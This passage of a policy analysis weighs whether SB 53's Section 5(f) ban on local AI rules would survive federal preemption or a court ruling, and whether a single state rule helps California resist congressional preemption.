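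Section 5(f) would probably survive (around an 80 percent chance). The chance is higher if Congress displaced the duties for only three years, since a judge would have little reason to treat a temporary suspension as the end of the state's system. It is lower if a court struck down the duties permanently, because the city could then argue that the Legislature's plan had failed altogether.

The ban on local rules would do the most damage if it survived a court ruling that SB 53's disclosure rules violated the First Amendment, a case that gets less attention than preemption by Congress. No federal rules would replace the disclosure rules. The ruling would not necessarily stop a city from requiring a safeguard that involved no compelled speech, but the ban, in Section 5(f), would. Large developers would have neither state disclosure duties nor local safety duties until the Legislature acted.

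Preemption by Congress would usually leave a smaller gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal audits, reports and emergency powers would replace the state's duties, so Californians would lose little protection on disclosure and gain some on auditing. Under a broad moratorium, they would lose nearly all protection, but federal law would also bar city rules, so it would make no practical difference whether Section 5(f) survived. A federal minimum might displace SB 53's weaker duties but leave Section 5(f) in place. The state could then set stricter rules than the federal ones, but cities couldn't.

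The Legislature could close the gap with a one-sentence amendment that suspends Section 5(f) while federal law or a court order prevents the state from enforcing the developers' main duties. Cities would regain whatever power federal law leaves them. The amendment would also give developers a reason not to challenge SB 53 in court, since winning could subject them to local rules in cities such as San Francisco. A more cautious version would suspend the ban only after the duties had been unenforceable for, say, six months, to avoid a rush of ordinances after a trial judge's temporary order.

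### Whether one state rule helps California in Washington

Supporters of federal preemption mostly complain about conflicting rules. The Washington Legal Foundation quotes Trump asking for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says the bill would prevent such a patchwork. That complaint would be more persuasive if San Francisco, Mountain View and Menlo Park each had their own audit rules. Because the ban keeps California to one rule, the Legislature can argue that states can coordinate without Congress. The argument is stronger because New York and Illinois then copied most of that rule.

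A single moderate law is also easier for Congress to adopt. Bullock notes that parts of the Great American AI Act's transparency section come almost word for word from SB 53. If Congress preempts SB 53 with a law modeled on it, California might lose control of its law but keep most of the policy, and possibly get a stronger regulator to enforce it.

The opposing argument is that a single state law is easier for Congress to preempt. Congress can replace SB 53 with similar federal duties, and few Californians would notice. Local rules would have their own defenders, including mayors, council members and the campaigners who won them. Bullock argues that state AI laws with politically powerful supporters, such as child safety laws, are much harder to preempt. The ban also weakens the Legislature's objection in principle to federal preemption, because the Legislature itself decided that California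 should have only one regulator, and Congress would be applying the same reasoning to the country.

Financial privacy is the nearest historical test, and it doesn't support the first view. In December 2003, a few months after SB 1 replaced the local ordinances, Congress made permanent the federal limits on state affiliate-sharing rules. Those limits later preempted part of SB 1. Uniform rules within California didn't satisfy the banks, because they wanted uniform rules nationwide.

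Section 5(f) probably makes little difference to whether Congress preempts SB 53. AI companies have the same reason to prefer one national rule with or without the ban, and people who argue publicly for preemption talk about 50 states and hardly mention cities. If the ban has any effect, it may slightly help California argue against an urgent federal takeover, but that is a weak reason for keeping it. The content of SB 53 seems much more important, because members of Congress who want strong AI rules will defend a state law more readily if it requires something that their own bill does not.
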